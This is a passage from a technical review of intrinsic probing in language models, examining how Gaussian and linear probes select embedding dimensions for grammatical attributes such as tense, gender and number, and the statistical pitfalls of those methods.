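A probe's estimate for a set of dimensions is the true mutual information minus a shortfall, which is the divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Write $D_C$ for the shortfall on the set $C$. The difference between the estimates for two sets is then

$$\hat I(A) - \hat I(B) = \big[I(T;R_A) - I(T;R_B)\big] - \big[D_A - D_B\big]$$

If the probe underestimates the information in both sets by 0.15 bits, the difference between the two estimates is still correct. If it underestimates $A$ by 0.3 bits, perhaps because those dimensions are far from Gaussian, and $B$ by only 0.05 bits, it will rank $B$ higher even when $A$ holds up to 0.25 bits more.

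Memorisation cancels in the same way, but only if the probe can recognise words equally well from both sets. Suppose set $A$ encodes tense, and the probe gets 88% of verbs right from it, whether or not they were in the training data. Set $B$ only identifies the word. From $B$, the probe gets the tense right for 95% of the verbs that were in the training data, and for half of the others by guessing. If 90% of the test verbs were in the training data, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. A search by accuracy would choose $B$, even though $B$ encodes tense only through the identity of the word.

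Using fewer dimensions also leaves a probe with fewer parameters. These are the numbers per attribute value:

| Dimensions | Gaussian probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 65 | 11 |
| 50 | 1,325 | 51 |
| 150 | 11,475 | 151 |
| 768 | 296,064 | 769 |

Using few dimensions does not by itself make a probe weak. Going from 768 dimensions to 50 removes more than 99% of the Gaussian probe's parameters, but it still has more than a linear probe on the whole vector, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted 71% of random word labels correctly. The comparison is rough because training adjusts a linear probe's weights to get the labels right, whereas the Gaussian probe only records means and covariances.

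A third argument is that a decomposable probe cannot adapt to each set of dimensions it scores. A search that retrained its probe 37,000 times would have 37,000 chances to fit quirks of the training data. The latent-variable probe avoids this because it uses one set of weights for every subset. The Gaussian probe, however, is in effect retrained each time, because restricting its means and covariances to a subset gives the same result as retraining it on that subset, apart from the scale of the covariance matrix under the posterior mode.

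### The information-theoretic reply

The researchers who developed these probes don't regard capacity as a fault. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* defines the best probe as the one with the highest estimate of mutual information, since every estimate is a lower bound. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues likewise expect that a better model of the vectors' distribution would tighten the bound and improve the probe. On this view, set $B$'s 90.5% is legitimate, because knowing which verb a vector represents reduces uncertainty about its tense.

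This position is reasonable for whole vectors, but it causes a problem for comparing dimensions. The proof that m-BERT's vectors hold all the information in the sentence assumes only that no two words in context get exactly the same vector. It is almost as plausible that no two words in context get exactly the same number in dimension 212. If so, dimension 212 alone determines the sentence and holds as much information about tense as all 768 dimensions together. The same goes for every other dimension, so all 768 would tie in a ranking by true mutual information.

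Computers store numbers with limited precision, so some words must share a value on a dimension, but few of the 17,488 verbs in the English training data for tense would. Nobody could train a probe to exploit these nearly unique values, because it would have to learn a separate answer for each one. The differences researchers find between dimensions therefore depend on the limits of their probes. In practice, a dimension is informative about tense if a line or a Gaussian can separate the tenses along it.

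Intrinsic probing thus needs a probe of limited capacity, but seeking the tightest bound can't determine how limited it should be. In one small example, the retrained linear probe found an NMI of 0.36 in 50 random dimensions, while the shared probe found 0.21, so the stronger probe makes arbitrary dimensions look more informative.

### Choosing dimensions is also fitting

The search learns from data which dimensions to select. There are about 2<sup>18</sup> pairs among 768 dimensions and about 2<sup>263</sup> sets of 50 (our calculation), so specifying one set of 50 takes about 263 bits. Greedy selection scores only about 37,000 sets, or 2<sup>15</sup>, but this count greatly understates the risk of overfitting because each step builds on any chance patterns that earlier steps fitted.

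Suppose that none of the 768 dimensions carries any information about tense, and that they vary independently. After training, the probe gives each dimension a small weight of the same size but random sign. Some dimensions will happen to agree with the tenses of the 2,059 verbs in the English validation data, and the 50 that agree best would together reach an accuracy of about 62% on those data. With only 200 validation words, which the filter of 100 word types per value would allow for an attribute with two values, they would reach more than 80%. A search that adds the best-scoring dimension at each step would easily find these dimensions, even though their accuracy on new test data would be 50%.

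Both papers on decomposable probes remove this inflation by reporting scores on separate test data. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak and colleagues chose dimensions on the test data, so their results lack this safeguard. But there is no particular reason for dimensions that score well by chance on the Czech data to do so on the Polish data, so this error should lower the overlap between languages that they report.

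Test data cannot show that the search found the right dimensions, though. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical chatbots' false answers, ranked neurons by two measures of how active each one was. The two top-50 lists shared between one and four neurons, yet they detected false answers about equally well. Random sets of 50 neurons also did well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

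*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found a similar disagreement between two methods of selecting neurons for detecting AI-written text. One method used a linear probe with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. The other selected neurons by how well each one alone separates AI-written from human-written text. The two methods selected largely different neurons, and for text from four of the language models tested, the linear probe also selected between 4 and 13 times fewer.

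The amount of data seems to matter less than the method. *RACE* (2026) selected neurons using subsets of 378 programming problems and compared these neurons with those selected using all 378. It measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 1% of neurons in the feed-forward layers, the overlap was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50 and 0.82 with 100. These figures probably overstate stability somewhat, because each subset is part of the full set. *RACE* also scores every neuron once, whereas in a greedy search, an early chance error changes which dimensions look useful afterwards.

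### Crossing rankings with probes

Until 2021, researchers usually judged a ranking by giving its top dimensions to the probe that had produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking, so a good probe can score well even on badly chosen dimensions.

To separate them, they tested every ranking with every probe. They used layers 2, 7 and 12 of m-BERT and 13 attributes in nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 52 language-attribute pairs, or 156 combinations across the three layers.

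For each combination, they ranked the dimensions by the linear probe's weights, by the Gaussian probe's greedy search and by Probeless, which uses the differences between class means. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly least useful dimensions came first, and added a random ranking. They gave the top dimensions from each of the seven rankings to a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, for every number of dimensions from 1 to 150, which produced 327,600 accuracy scores.

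The random and reversed rankings serve as baselines. If a ranking is good, a probe should perform better on its top dimensions than on random ones, and better on random ones than on its bottom dimensions, which the reversed ranking selects first. This held for both probes and all three methods, with statistically significant differences over the 156 combinations. The tests probably overstate the significance, because the three layers of one language and attribute are hardly independent, but the result is consistent. All three methods therefore find dimensions that are more informative than average.

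The results look much less orderly when one compares scores from different probes. Antverg and Belinkov grouped the 156 combinations with a clustering algorithm and found three patterns:

| Pattern | What they observed |
|---|---|
| Standard (almost half of the combinations) | All the rankings in their proper order beat the random ranking, which beats all the reversed ones |
| Gaussian above linear | Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the Gaussian probe does better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe does with its own ranking |
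| Linear above Gaussian | The linear probe does better with random or reversed rankings than the Gaussian probe does with its own ranking |

They had told the algorithm to form three groups, so the number of patterns is partly their choice. But the last two patterns are enough to discredit the usual method of evaluation, which compares each probe on its own ranking. In these cases, a researcher using that method would prefer the ranking that came with the better probe, although that probe would have won even with the dimensions that its own ranking put last.

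Antverg and Belinkov attribute the second pattern to memorisation. Most of the part-of-speech combinations show this pattern, and parts of speech include many function words, such as pronouns and determiners, whose labels a probe can memorise. In the third pattern, the Gaussian probe's accuracy levels off early or declines, sometimes to below that of always predicting the most common label. They attribute this to dimensions that do not follow a Gaussian distribution. The posterior mode also produces overly narrow Gaussians for rare values, which could have the same effect.

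The outcome also depends on the number of dimensions. The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear one on six of the seven rankings with 10 dimensions, and on five with 50 or 150. When each probe used its own ranking, the Gaussian one was more accurate at 10 and 50 dimensions, but the linear one was more accurate at 150. Since the Gaussian probe still did better on most rankings at 150 dimensions, its lower accuracy there was probably due to its own ranking.

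With few dimensions, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. Its own ranking became better only with more dimensions. In the earlier example with three made-up dimensions, greedy selection likewise finds the better single dimension, while ranking by weight finds the better pair. A short list of high-weight dimensions can include some that are useful in combination with dimensions not on the list.

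Antverg and Belinkov say the Gaussian ranking gets worse as the sets grow because of two known weaknesses: greedy selection becomes more likely to miss the best set, and the Gaussian probe misses informative dimensions whose values don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Probeless, which uses no probe, usually did worse than both other rankings in this test.

The Gaussian ranking also has less in common with the other two. Two random lists of 100 dimensions out of 768 would share 13 on average, and three would share 1.7. All three methods shared more than 1.7 in every combination, but the largest overlap was usually between Probeless and the ranking by weight. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* reports a similar split for parts of speech. Its own method, which compares means as Probeless does, had an overlap of at least 0.23 with every other method except the Gaussian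 one. The low overlap doesn't make the Gaussian ranking wrong, because its greedy selection avoids dimensions that repeat information from those already selected, while the other two methods can list many near-copies.

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) adopted the main recommendation, to evaluate a ranking with a method that differs in principle from the one that produced it. Using another probe only partly meets this standard, because both probes measure what a classifier can extract. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also tested the rankings by changing the selected dimensions inside the model.

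### The Gaussian probe is less selective

Antverg and Belinkov also ran control tasks. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one in every combination and with every ranking. They found the same in XLM-R.

The parameter counts may explain why the difference appears only after a certain point. With one dimension, both probes have two parameters per value. With 50, the Gaussian probe has 26 times as many as the linear one, and with 150, 76 times as many. A frequent word such as "was" contributes thousands of nearly identical vectors to the data for its label. The more covariances the probe estimates, the more closely its Gaussian for that label can fit those vectors.

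Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian probe is memorising, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it can memorise more easily. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious, taking low selectivity to leave it unclear what a probe has relied on. The Gaussian probe was also less selective in all 156 combinations, including those where its accuracy on the real task was poor, so low selectivity alone can't explain why it wins in some combinations and loses in others. Some of its advantage may come from its curved decision boundaries.

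Selectivity is also harder to interpret after the dimensions have been selected. If a search picks the 50 best dimensions for tense and the control task uses the same 50, the control probe's accuracy will be lower than it could be, because those dimensions weren't chosen for its random labels. This makes the selectivity too high. Running a separate search for the random labels would make the control fairer. The comparison between the two probes doesn't have this problem, because they used the same rankings.

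### Test words the probe has never seen

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise words, but researchers can also make memorising them useless. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak and colleagues did this by splitting the data by lemma, so that no form of a test verb appeared in the training data. They also dropped every lemma that occurred fewer than 20 times in its part of the split.

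In the example above, set $B$ gave 90.5% accuracy because the probe recognised verbs from its training data. If the data were divided by lemma, the probe would recognise none of the test verbs, and accuracy with $B$ would fall to 50%. Set $A$ would stay at 88%, so the search would choose it. A control task could only have shown that memorisation was possible, whereas dividing by lemma changes the score that the search uses and therefore which dimensions it selects.

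Testing on new lemmas avoids a problem that Hewitt and Liang, and later Li and colleagues, found with subtracting control accuracy: words are easier to identify from some representations than from others. Even if a probe can identify every training word from a set of dimensions, that doesn't help it on new lemmas.

Dividing the data by word form alone would not be enough. If "sleeps" is in the training data and "slept" is in the test data, a probe that has learned to label any form of "sleep" as present will get "slept" wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reported this problem with pairs of nearly identical texts that had opposite labels. When the texts were divided at random, so that one of a pair could be in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe on one layer had only 24% accuracy, well below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised this to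 56%. The paper concluded that scores from a division with this kind of leakage should not be used to choose layers, and the same must be true for choosing dimensions.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applied the same principle to whole texts. In every model tested, a probe trained to separate one text the model had memorised from one control text was always right, but it had learned the words of the texts and nothing about memorisation. The study therefore tested each probe on a text left out of its training data.

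Holding out lemmas doesn't remove every shortcut. If m-BERT splits "walked" and "jumped" into fragments that include a shared "-ed", the probe can learn to recognise that fragment and label new verbs correctly. This could count as finding how tense is encoded in English, or as memorising a suffix instead of a word. Irregular verbs such as "slept" would help distinguish these two interpretations. When an attribute depends on meaning, a probe could also rely on similarities in meaning, for instance by learning that words for people and animals are animate.

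The method also fails for values that belong to only a few lemmas. English has two articles, "the" and "a". If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the training data has no examples of the value the probe has to predict. Very frequent lemmas cause a milder problem. "Be" accounts for a large share of English verbs, so it changes the composition of whichever part of the data contains it.

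The two safeguards don't combine well on the same data. If no test word occurs in the training data, the control probe can only guess. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) had this problem when it probed for the statistics of short word sequences and used separate sequences for training and testing. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, so selectivity came out higher than the score on the real task. It would be better to split the data by lemma for the search and the reported scores, and to run the control task separately on an ordinary split. Repeating Antverg and Belinkov's crossed experiment with held-out lemmas would test their explanation directly. If the Gaussian probe's advantage comes from memorising words, it should disappear.

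### Controls for the whole search

Most of these controls test a finished probe or a finished ranking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the entire method on versions of a model in which there should be nothing to find. The score on the real model counts as evidence only if it clearly exceeds the scores on these null models. For dimension selection, this would mean repeating the training, the search and the final scoring for each null model. With 99 null models, a real score higher than all of them would have a p-value of 0.01. This is practical because a search with a decomposable probe can take minutes or less.

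What such a test shows depends on what one randomises:

| What to randomise | What a high score on the null model would show |
|---|---|
| Labels, separately for each occurrence | The search and the scoring overfit |
| Labels, once for each word type | The selected dimensions identify words |
| The model's weights | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| The axes, by rotating all vectors in the same way | The original dimensions are no better than arbitrary directions |

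Shuffling labels separately for each occurrence is the least demanding of these controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a related control, shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs, with ten shuffles for each of three versions of its models. On a task with two answers, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%. This rules out an error in the procedure, but it is weak evidence about whether probes memorise words, because a word's shuffled label in the training data doesn't predict its label in the test data.

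Rotation seems best suited to intrinsic probing. It replaces each dimension with a mixture of all 768, without changing how much information the whole vector holds or how many parameters the probe has. A linear or Gaussian probe fitted by maximum likelihood to the whole vector would make the same predictions before and after rotation. Any advantage of the original dimensions over rotated ones would therefore come from how m-BERT arranges information along its axes, which is what intrinsic probing is meant to discover. If the best 50 rotated dimensions scored as well as the best 50 original ones, it would make little sense to say that particular dimensions encode tense.

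Random sets of dimensions are a simpler control, but one random ranking per combination, as in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, gives only a rough idea of how well random dimensions perform. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which looked for neurons that help to detect false answers, drew 250 random sets for each of seven sizes from 4 to 256. Each random set had the same number of neurons from every layer as the selected set. On one collection of questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and size. On another, the advantage varied by model, lasting up to 64 neurons for one and up to 128 for another. The advantage was clearest for very small sets, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

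### Which claims survive

The safest claim is that one set of dimensions makes an attribute easier to predict than another set of the same size, when the language, layer and probe are the same. The probe then has the same number of parameters and the same training data for both sets. Scoring on held-out lemmas addresses the main remaining objection, that one set may be better only at identifying words. Antverg and Belinkov's random and reversed rankings support such claims for both probes.

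Comparisons between attributes or languages are weaker, because the amount of training data and the number of values differ. For instance, the Gaussian probe's poor results on Latin may be partly due to how it estimates covariances from few words. Comparing two rankings by the accuracy of two different probes is unsound. A high score also doesn't justify the claim that m-BERT encodes tense only in the selected 50 dimensions, since very different sets can do almost as well.

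Comparisons between sets of different sizes are also less reliable than they appear. When a search goes from 10 dimensions to 50, the probe gains capacity as well as information, and the Gaussian probe has twenty times as many parameters. Any count of how many dimensions an attribute needs therefore depends on the probe's capacity as well as the information in those dimensions.

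## How many dimensions a property takes up

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* reports that a grammatical attribute takes up about 35 of m-BERT's 768 dimensions and about 10 of fastText's 300, averaged over all the attributes studied in 36 languages. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran the greedy search with their Gaussian probe up to 50 dimensions and tracked the best score so far (LBNMI). The two counts mark roughly where adding dimensions stops helping much, but the paper gives no threshold for them.

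### fastText against m-BERT

With its best two dimensions, fastText averages an LBNMI of 0.306, about twice m-BERT's score. In some cases those two dimensions yield half the LBNMI that 50 do, and going beyond ten adds little. m-BERT gains substantially from 2 dimensions to 10 and again from 10 to 50, where fastText leads by only 0.053. For English tense, two m-BERT dimensions largely separate past from present verbs, but two fastText dimensions separate them more cleanly.

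Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information in fewer dimensions than m-BERT does. The contrast is weaker as a share of the vector, since 10 of fastText's 300 dimensions is 3.3% and 35 of m-BERT's 768 is 4.6%. The raw count matters more to someone who wants to inspect the dimensions by hand.

One likely reason for the difference is that fastText builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, so "walked" and "jumped" both get a contribution from "-ed". m-BERT's vectors also have to encode the rest of the sentence. Part of the difference may come from the probe, though, because the posterior mode narrows m-BERT's Gaussians more than fastText's.

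The figure of 35 also depends on the probe. LBNMI does not show declines in the plain score, so its curve levels off either when the remaining dimensions add no new information or when the Gaussian probe cannot use what they add. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that accuracy with 50 dimensions was about as high as with the full vector, which suggests that the other dimensions add little. But the full-vector score comes from the same probe, which must estimate far more parameters for the full vector and so may miss information there too.

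With 50 dimensions, fastText does better than m-BERT on most attributes, but not on animacy, gender or number. Context could explain the exception for number, since "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", but fastText gives it the same vector in both. However, a noun's case often depends on context too, and fastText does better on case.

The Indic languages are the only ones in which m-BERT is ahead with two dimensions. The choice of attributes may have contributed, because each language's average covers only the attributes that its treebank supports. Hindi has number, case and gender, and m-BERT generally does better on two of those three. This can't be the whole explanation, since number is the only attribute for Afrikaans and Persian, and m-BERT isn't ahead with two dimensions in either.

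### Counts by tag, task and layer

Dalvi and colleagues counted neurons for individual tags, such as "noun" or "month of the year". They studied translation models and language models built from LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. For each tag, they selected neurons in order of their weight in a linear probe, largest first, until the selected neurons made up 25% of the tag's total weight.

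Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen neurons. Question adverbs such as "where", German postpositions and the end-of-sentence mark needed fewer than ten, and month names only a couple. Dalvi and colleagues describe this as a difference between open classes of words, which keep gaining members, and closed ones. The difference may have little to do with grammar. There are only twelve months, so a probe can find their names by recognising twelve words. The ten words that most strongly activated one "month" neuron were nine month names and "presidential".

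They also found neurons that several tags shared. Some responded to adjectives of every kind, while others were specific to comparatives or superlatives. Adding up the counts for separate tags would therefore overstate how many neurons a whole task needs.

Durrani and colleagues counted the neurons needed for whole tasks in four models: BERT, XLNet (a transformer of the same size with a different training objective), ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. They joined all the layers of each model into one long vector. The table gives the smallest sets of neurons on which a retrained probe came within half a point of the accuracy reached with all neurons.

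| Task | Labels | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 44 | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Word meaning (location, event and so on) | 73 | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 22 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Detailed syntactic role | 1,272 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |
| Dimensions available | | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

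From these counts, they conclude that syntax takes more neurons than properties of single words. But the tasks also differ in their number of labels and amount of training data. Syntactic roles have 1,272 labels, and telling so many apart should take more dimensions however the model arranges them. Dividing sentences into phrases involves only 22 labels, fewer than tagging parts of speech, but it had about a quarter as many training sentences.

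The probes' penalties also differed between tasks. For BERT, the automatic search chose penalties for parts of speech that were 100 times stronger on absolute weights and 10,000 times stronger on squared weights than those for syntactic roles. Since the penalties shape the ranking of dimensions, they could affect how many top-ranked dimensions a probe needs.

The counts also depend on the accuracy threshold. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two points instead of half a point, BERT's count fell from 400 neurons to 250 for parts of speech and from 1,500 to 698 for syntactic roles. The tasks stay in the same order, but a neuron count means little without its threshold.

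Joining the layers also shows which layers the selected neurons come from. Most neurons selected for parts of speech and word meaning came from lower layers, while most selected for syntactic roles came from the final ones. The exception was BERT, where every layer contributed to every task, though the middle layers contributed most for word meaning and the final layers most for syntactic roles.

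XLNet was the most localised of the four models. It needed about as many neurons as BERT for parts of speech overall, but far fewer for each tag, so its tags shared fewer neurons. The search produced the same penalties for both models on this task, so this comparison is more convincing than the one between tasks.

### Two genders and three

In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, m-BERT's NMI for gender is higher in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. NMI also rises more slowly over the first dimensions in Russian and Polish. Stańczak and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the harder task of distinguishing three genders, and take the slower rise to mean that m-BERT spreads gender over more dimensions in those two languages.

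The Russian and Polish curves could be flatter even if m-BERT used a single dimension for each distinction in all four languages, because separating one gender from the rest removes a smaller share of the uncertainty when there are three genders than when there are two. Suppose that three genders are equally common, giving an entropy of 1.58 bits. A dimension that perfectly separates feminine words from all others removes 0.92 bits, for an NMI of 0.58. With two equally common genders, a dimension that perfectly separates them gives an NMI of 1.

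Probing each gender against the rest would give every language a series of two-way tasks and make the curves easier to compare. Even then, four languages are too few to isolate the effect of a third gender, especially since Russian and Polish are closely related and their endings usually combine gender with case and number.

### Grammaticality in newer models

All these studies used models from 2019 or earlier. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* examined six open models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Grammaticality is a property of a whole sentence rather than a word, so the study's counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

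The training data was built from 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, with ungrammatical versions made by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. The probe's input was the model's vector for the last token of each sentence, usually the punctuation mark. The test sentences were of a different kind, so memorising the training sentences would not help the probe. One test pair was "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one detail.

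The study concatenated the vectors from all layers and selected neurons with the LASSO, increasing the penalty until only a chosen share of the weights, from 0.01% to 0.5%, was nonzero. The table gives the approximate number of neurons in each share, which we calculated from the size of each model. The last column gives the BLiMP score of a probe with access to all of the model's best layer. This score is the probability that the probe rates a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 0.5.

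| Model | Neurons in all layers | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | Best whole layer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 4 | 17 | 33 | 164 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59,904 | 6 | 30 | 60 | 300 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 131,072 | 14 | 66 | 132 | 656 | 0.75–0.76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 131,072 | 14 | 66 | 132 | 656 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 14 | 66 | 132 | 656 | 0.76 |
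| Gemma-2-9B | 150,528 | 16 | 76 | 151 | 753 | 0.79 |

The 0.01% sets have only about 4 to 16 neurons, but new probes still worked well on them. The selected neurons' lead over random sets of the same size grew as the sets shrank, as one would expect if many neurons carry a little information about grammaticality and a few carry much more. The little that each neuron carries adds up in a random set of several hundred, but not in a random set of ten.

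The difference between 0.01% and the 4% of BERT's neurons needed for parts of speech doesn't show that newer models concentrate information more, because the two studies used different standards. Durrani and colleagues required almost the full accuracy, while the newer study measured how well a set of fixed size performs. The whole-layer scores in the table are also well below perfect, so a small set has less performance to match.

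The selected neurons came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last. But probes trained on one whole layer at a time generally did best on the middle layers (layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example), so the location of the selected neurons is a poor guide to where grammaticality is easiest to read. The LASSO may have favoured the last layer because values tend to grow towards a model's last layers. Without rescaling, the LASSO favours dimensions with large values, which need only small weights, and the paper describes rescaling the dimensions for the whole-layer probes but not for the LASSO.

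### Enough is not the same as indispensable

The results so far suggest that a few well-chosen dimensions are enough to predict many properties. They do not establish that the model stores a property only in those dimensions, with little or no information about it in the others.

Let $C$ be the selected set and $\bar{C}$ all the other dimensions. The information in the whole representation can be split in two ways:

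$$I(T;R) = I(T;R_C) + I(T;R_{\bar{C}} \mid R_C) = I(T;R_{\bar{C}}) + I(T;R_C \mid R_{\bar{C}})$$

The selected set is sufficient if $I(T;R_{\bar{C}} \mid R_C)$ is close to zero, so the other dimensions add almost nothing to it. It is necessary if $I(T;R_C \mid R_{\bar{C}})$ is well above zero, so the other dimensions cannot replace it. A set can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if two dimensions are exact copies, either one carries as much information as both, so neither is necessary. With real vectors, a probe has to estimate these quantities, so "sufficient" and "necessary" describe what a probe can extract, not what the model itself does with the dimensions.

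For a less extreme example, suppose that all 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 within each tense and vary independently. In 35 strong dimensions, the average is 0.4 for past verbs and −0.4 for present ones. In the other 733, it is only 0.08 and −0.08. If the tenses are equally common, the best possible probe has these accuracies:

| Dimensions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One strong | 65.5 |
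| One weak | 53.2 |
| All 35 strong | 99.1 |
| All 733 weak | 98.5 |
| All 768 | 99.9 |

With plenty of data, a greedy search would pick the 35 strong dimensions first, and its curve would then go almost flat. Yet the remaining dimensions could still predict tense with 98.5% accuracy if all 35 were deleted. The 35 dimensions would be enough to predict tense, but it would be false to say that the model stores tense only in them.

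m-BERT seems to have redundancy of this kind. In the comparison by Stańczak and colleagues, a probe retrained on 250 random dimensions averaged an NMI of 0.70, against 0.81 for all 768. One could divide the 768 dimensions at random into three separate groups of 250, with 18 left over, and each group would be expected to score 0.70. None of the three can be necessary for reaching that score, because the other two reach it without any of the same dimensions.

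The scores for small random sets suggest that m-BERT stores each attribute in more than 35 dimensions. A random 250 include about 11 of the 35, which might be enough to explain their score, but a random 50 include only two or three on average, and the retrained probe still gets 0.36 from those 50. The *best* two dimensions in the 36-language study gave about half of fastText's 0.306, or roughly 0.15, so two or three of the 35 could hardly yield 0.36 by themselves. This comparison is rough, because the two scores come from different probes, and the retrained one covers only six attributes.

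Dalvi and colleagues have more direct evidence from their LSTM models. They kept the top or bottom tenth of the neurons in their ranking and measured accuracy on English parts of speech, first using the original probe with the remaining neurons set to zero, and then training a new probe on the neurons they had kept.

| Model | Neurons kept | Original probe (%) | New probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | All | 93.5 | – |
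| Translation | Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Translation | Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Language model | All | 92.9 | – |
| Language model | Top 10% | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Language model | Bottom 10% | 18.4 | 62.4 |

A new probe trained on only the bottom tenth of the translation model's neurons reaches 80.6% accuracy. The original probe is almost useless when restricted to these neurons, but because it had relied on better ones, its failure is weak evidence about how much information these neurons hold.

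The same problem affects a comparison by Durrani and colleagues. With BERT, the top fifth of the neurons gave 90% accuracy on parts of speech and a random fifth gave 28%. Both figures come from an already trained probe with the remaining neurons set to zero, so they probably exaggerate how concentrated the information is.

The bottom neurons might reach 80.6% only by helping to identify words, since giving each word its most common tag, and unknown words the most common tag overall, is right 91.6% of the time on this task. In that case they would duplicate word identity, and showing that they also duplicate grammatical information would require a test on words absent from the training data.

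Redundancy also differed between the translation models and the language models. With new probes each time, the top tenth of dimensions beat the bottom tenth by an average of 12.8 points across four tagging tasks in the translation models, and by 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models distribute information more evenly, but add that the architecture could be responsible, since their translation models read sentences in both directions and their language models in only one.

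To test whether a selected set is necessary, one could delete it, search the remaining dimensions and train a new probe on the ones selected. In the made-up example, the next 35 dimensions would give only 68% accuracy, although all 733 remaining dimensions together give 98.5%. If the model instead held a second copy of the strong dimensions, the next 35 would give 99.1% again. The first search gives the same result in both cases, reaching 99.1% accuracy with 35 dimensions and improving little after that.

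## Whether languages share the same dimensions

Suppose one search finds the 50 dimensions of m-BERT that best predict grammatical number in Russian, and another does the same for Portuguese. If the two lists mostly overlap, m-BERT has probably learned a single notion of number that it uses for both languages. This could help explain why a multilingual model trained on labelled English sentences can often do the same task in Russian, even though it was never given pairs of translated sentences. If the lists overlap no more than random ones would, m-BERT may encode number separately for each language, or the two searches may have picked different dimensions from a larger set that both languages use.

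### Overlap by chance

Two random lists would also share some dimensions. Each of the 50 Russian dimensions has a 50 in 768 chance of appearing on a random Portuguese list, so the expected overlap is 50 × 50 / 768, or about 3.3 dimensions (6.5% of a list).

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak and colleagues use a permutation test to decide whether a larger overlap is significant. The test keeps the size of both lists, replaces their contents with random dimensions many times, and counts how often the random lists share at least as many dimensions as the real ones. That proportion is the p-value. One can also calculate it exactly, because the number of shared dimensions $M$ follows a hypergeometric distribution:

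$$P(M = m) = \frac{\binom{50}{m}\binom{718}{50-m}}{\binom{768}{50}}$$

The numerator counts the lists that contain $m$ of the 50 Russian dimensions and take the rest from the other 718. Adding up the terms gives these probabilities:

| Shared dimensions | Probability of at least this many by chance (%) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.077 |
| 11 | 0.016 |
| 12 | 0.0029 |

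For a single pair of languages, seven shared dimensions would be significant at the usual 5% level. But Stańczak and colleagues compare 666 pairs for grammatical number alone, and about 24 of these would share seven or more dimensions even if each language's dimensions were chosen at random.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction deals with this by making the threshold stricter. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/666, the second with 0.05/665 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive among all the pairs below 5%. The correction works even if the tests depend on each other, as they do here, since the Russian list is used in 36 comparisons.

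If the correction for multiple comparisons is applied separately to each attribute, a pair of languages needs 12 shared dimensions to count as significant for number. Polarity (whether a word is negative or affirmative) has only three pairs, so the first pair needs only eight shared dimensions to pass. The proportion of significant pairs is therefore not a fair measure of which attributes languages share most.

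### Forty-three languages

Stańczak and colleagues selected 50 dimensions from the last layer of each model for every available combination of 43 languages and 14 attributes, including part of speech. On average, two languages shared about ten of their 50 dimensions for an attribute, three times as many as expected by chance.

The table shows the percentage of language pairs with significant overlap. The last row combines all 14 attributes, weighting each by its number of pairs.

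| Attribute | Pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Comparison (as in "big", "bigger") | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| All 14 | 3,196 | 14 | 30 | 42 |

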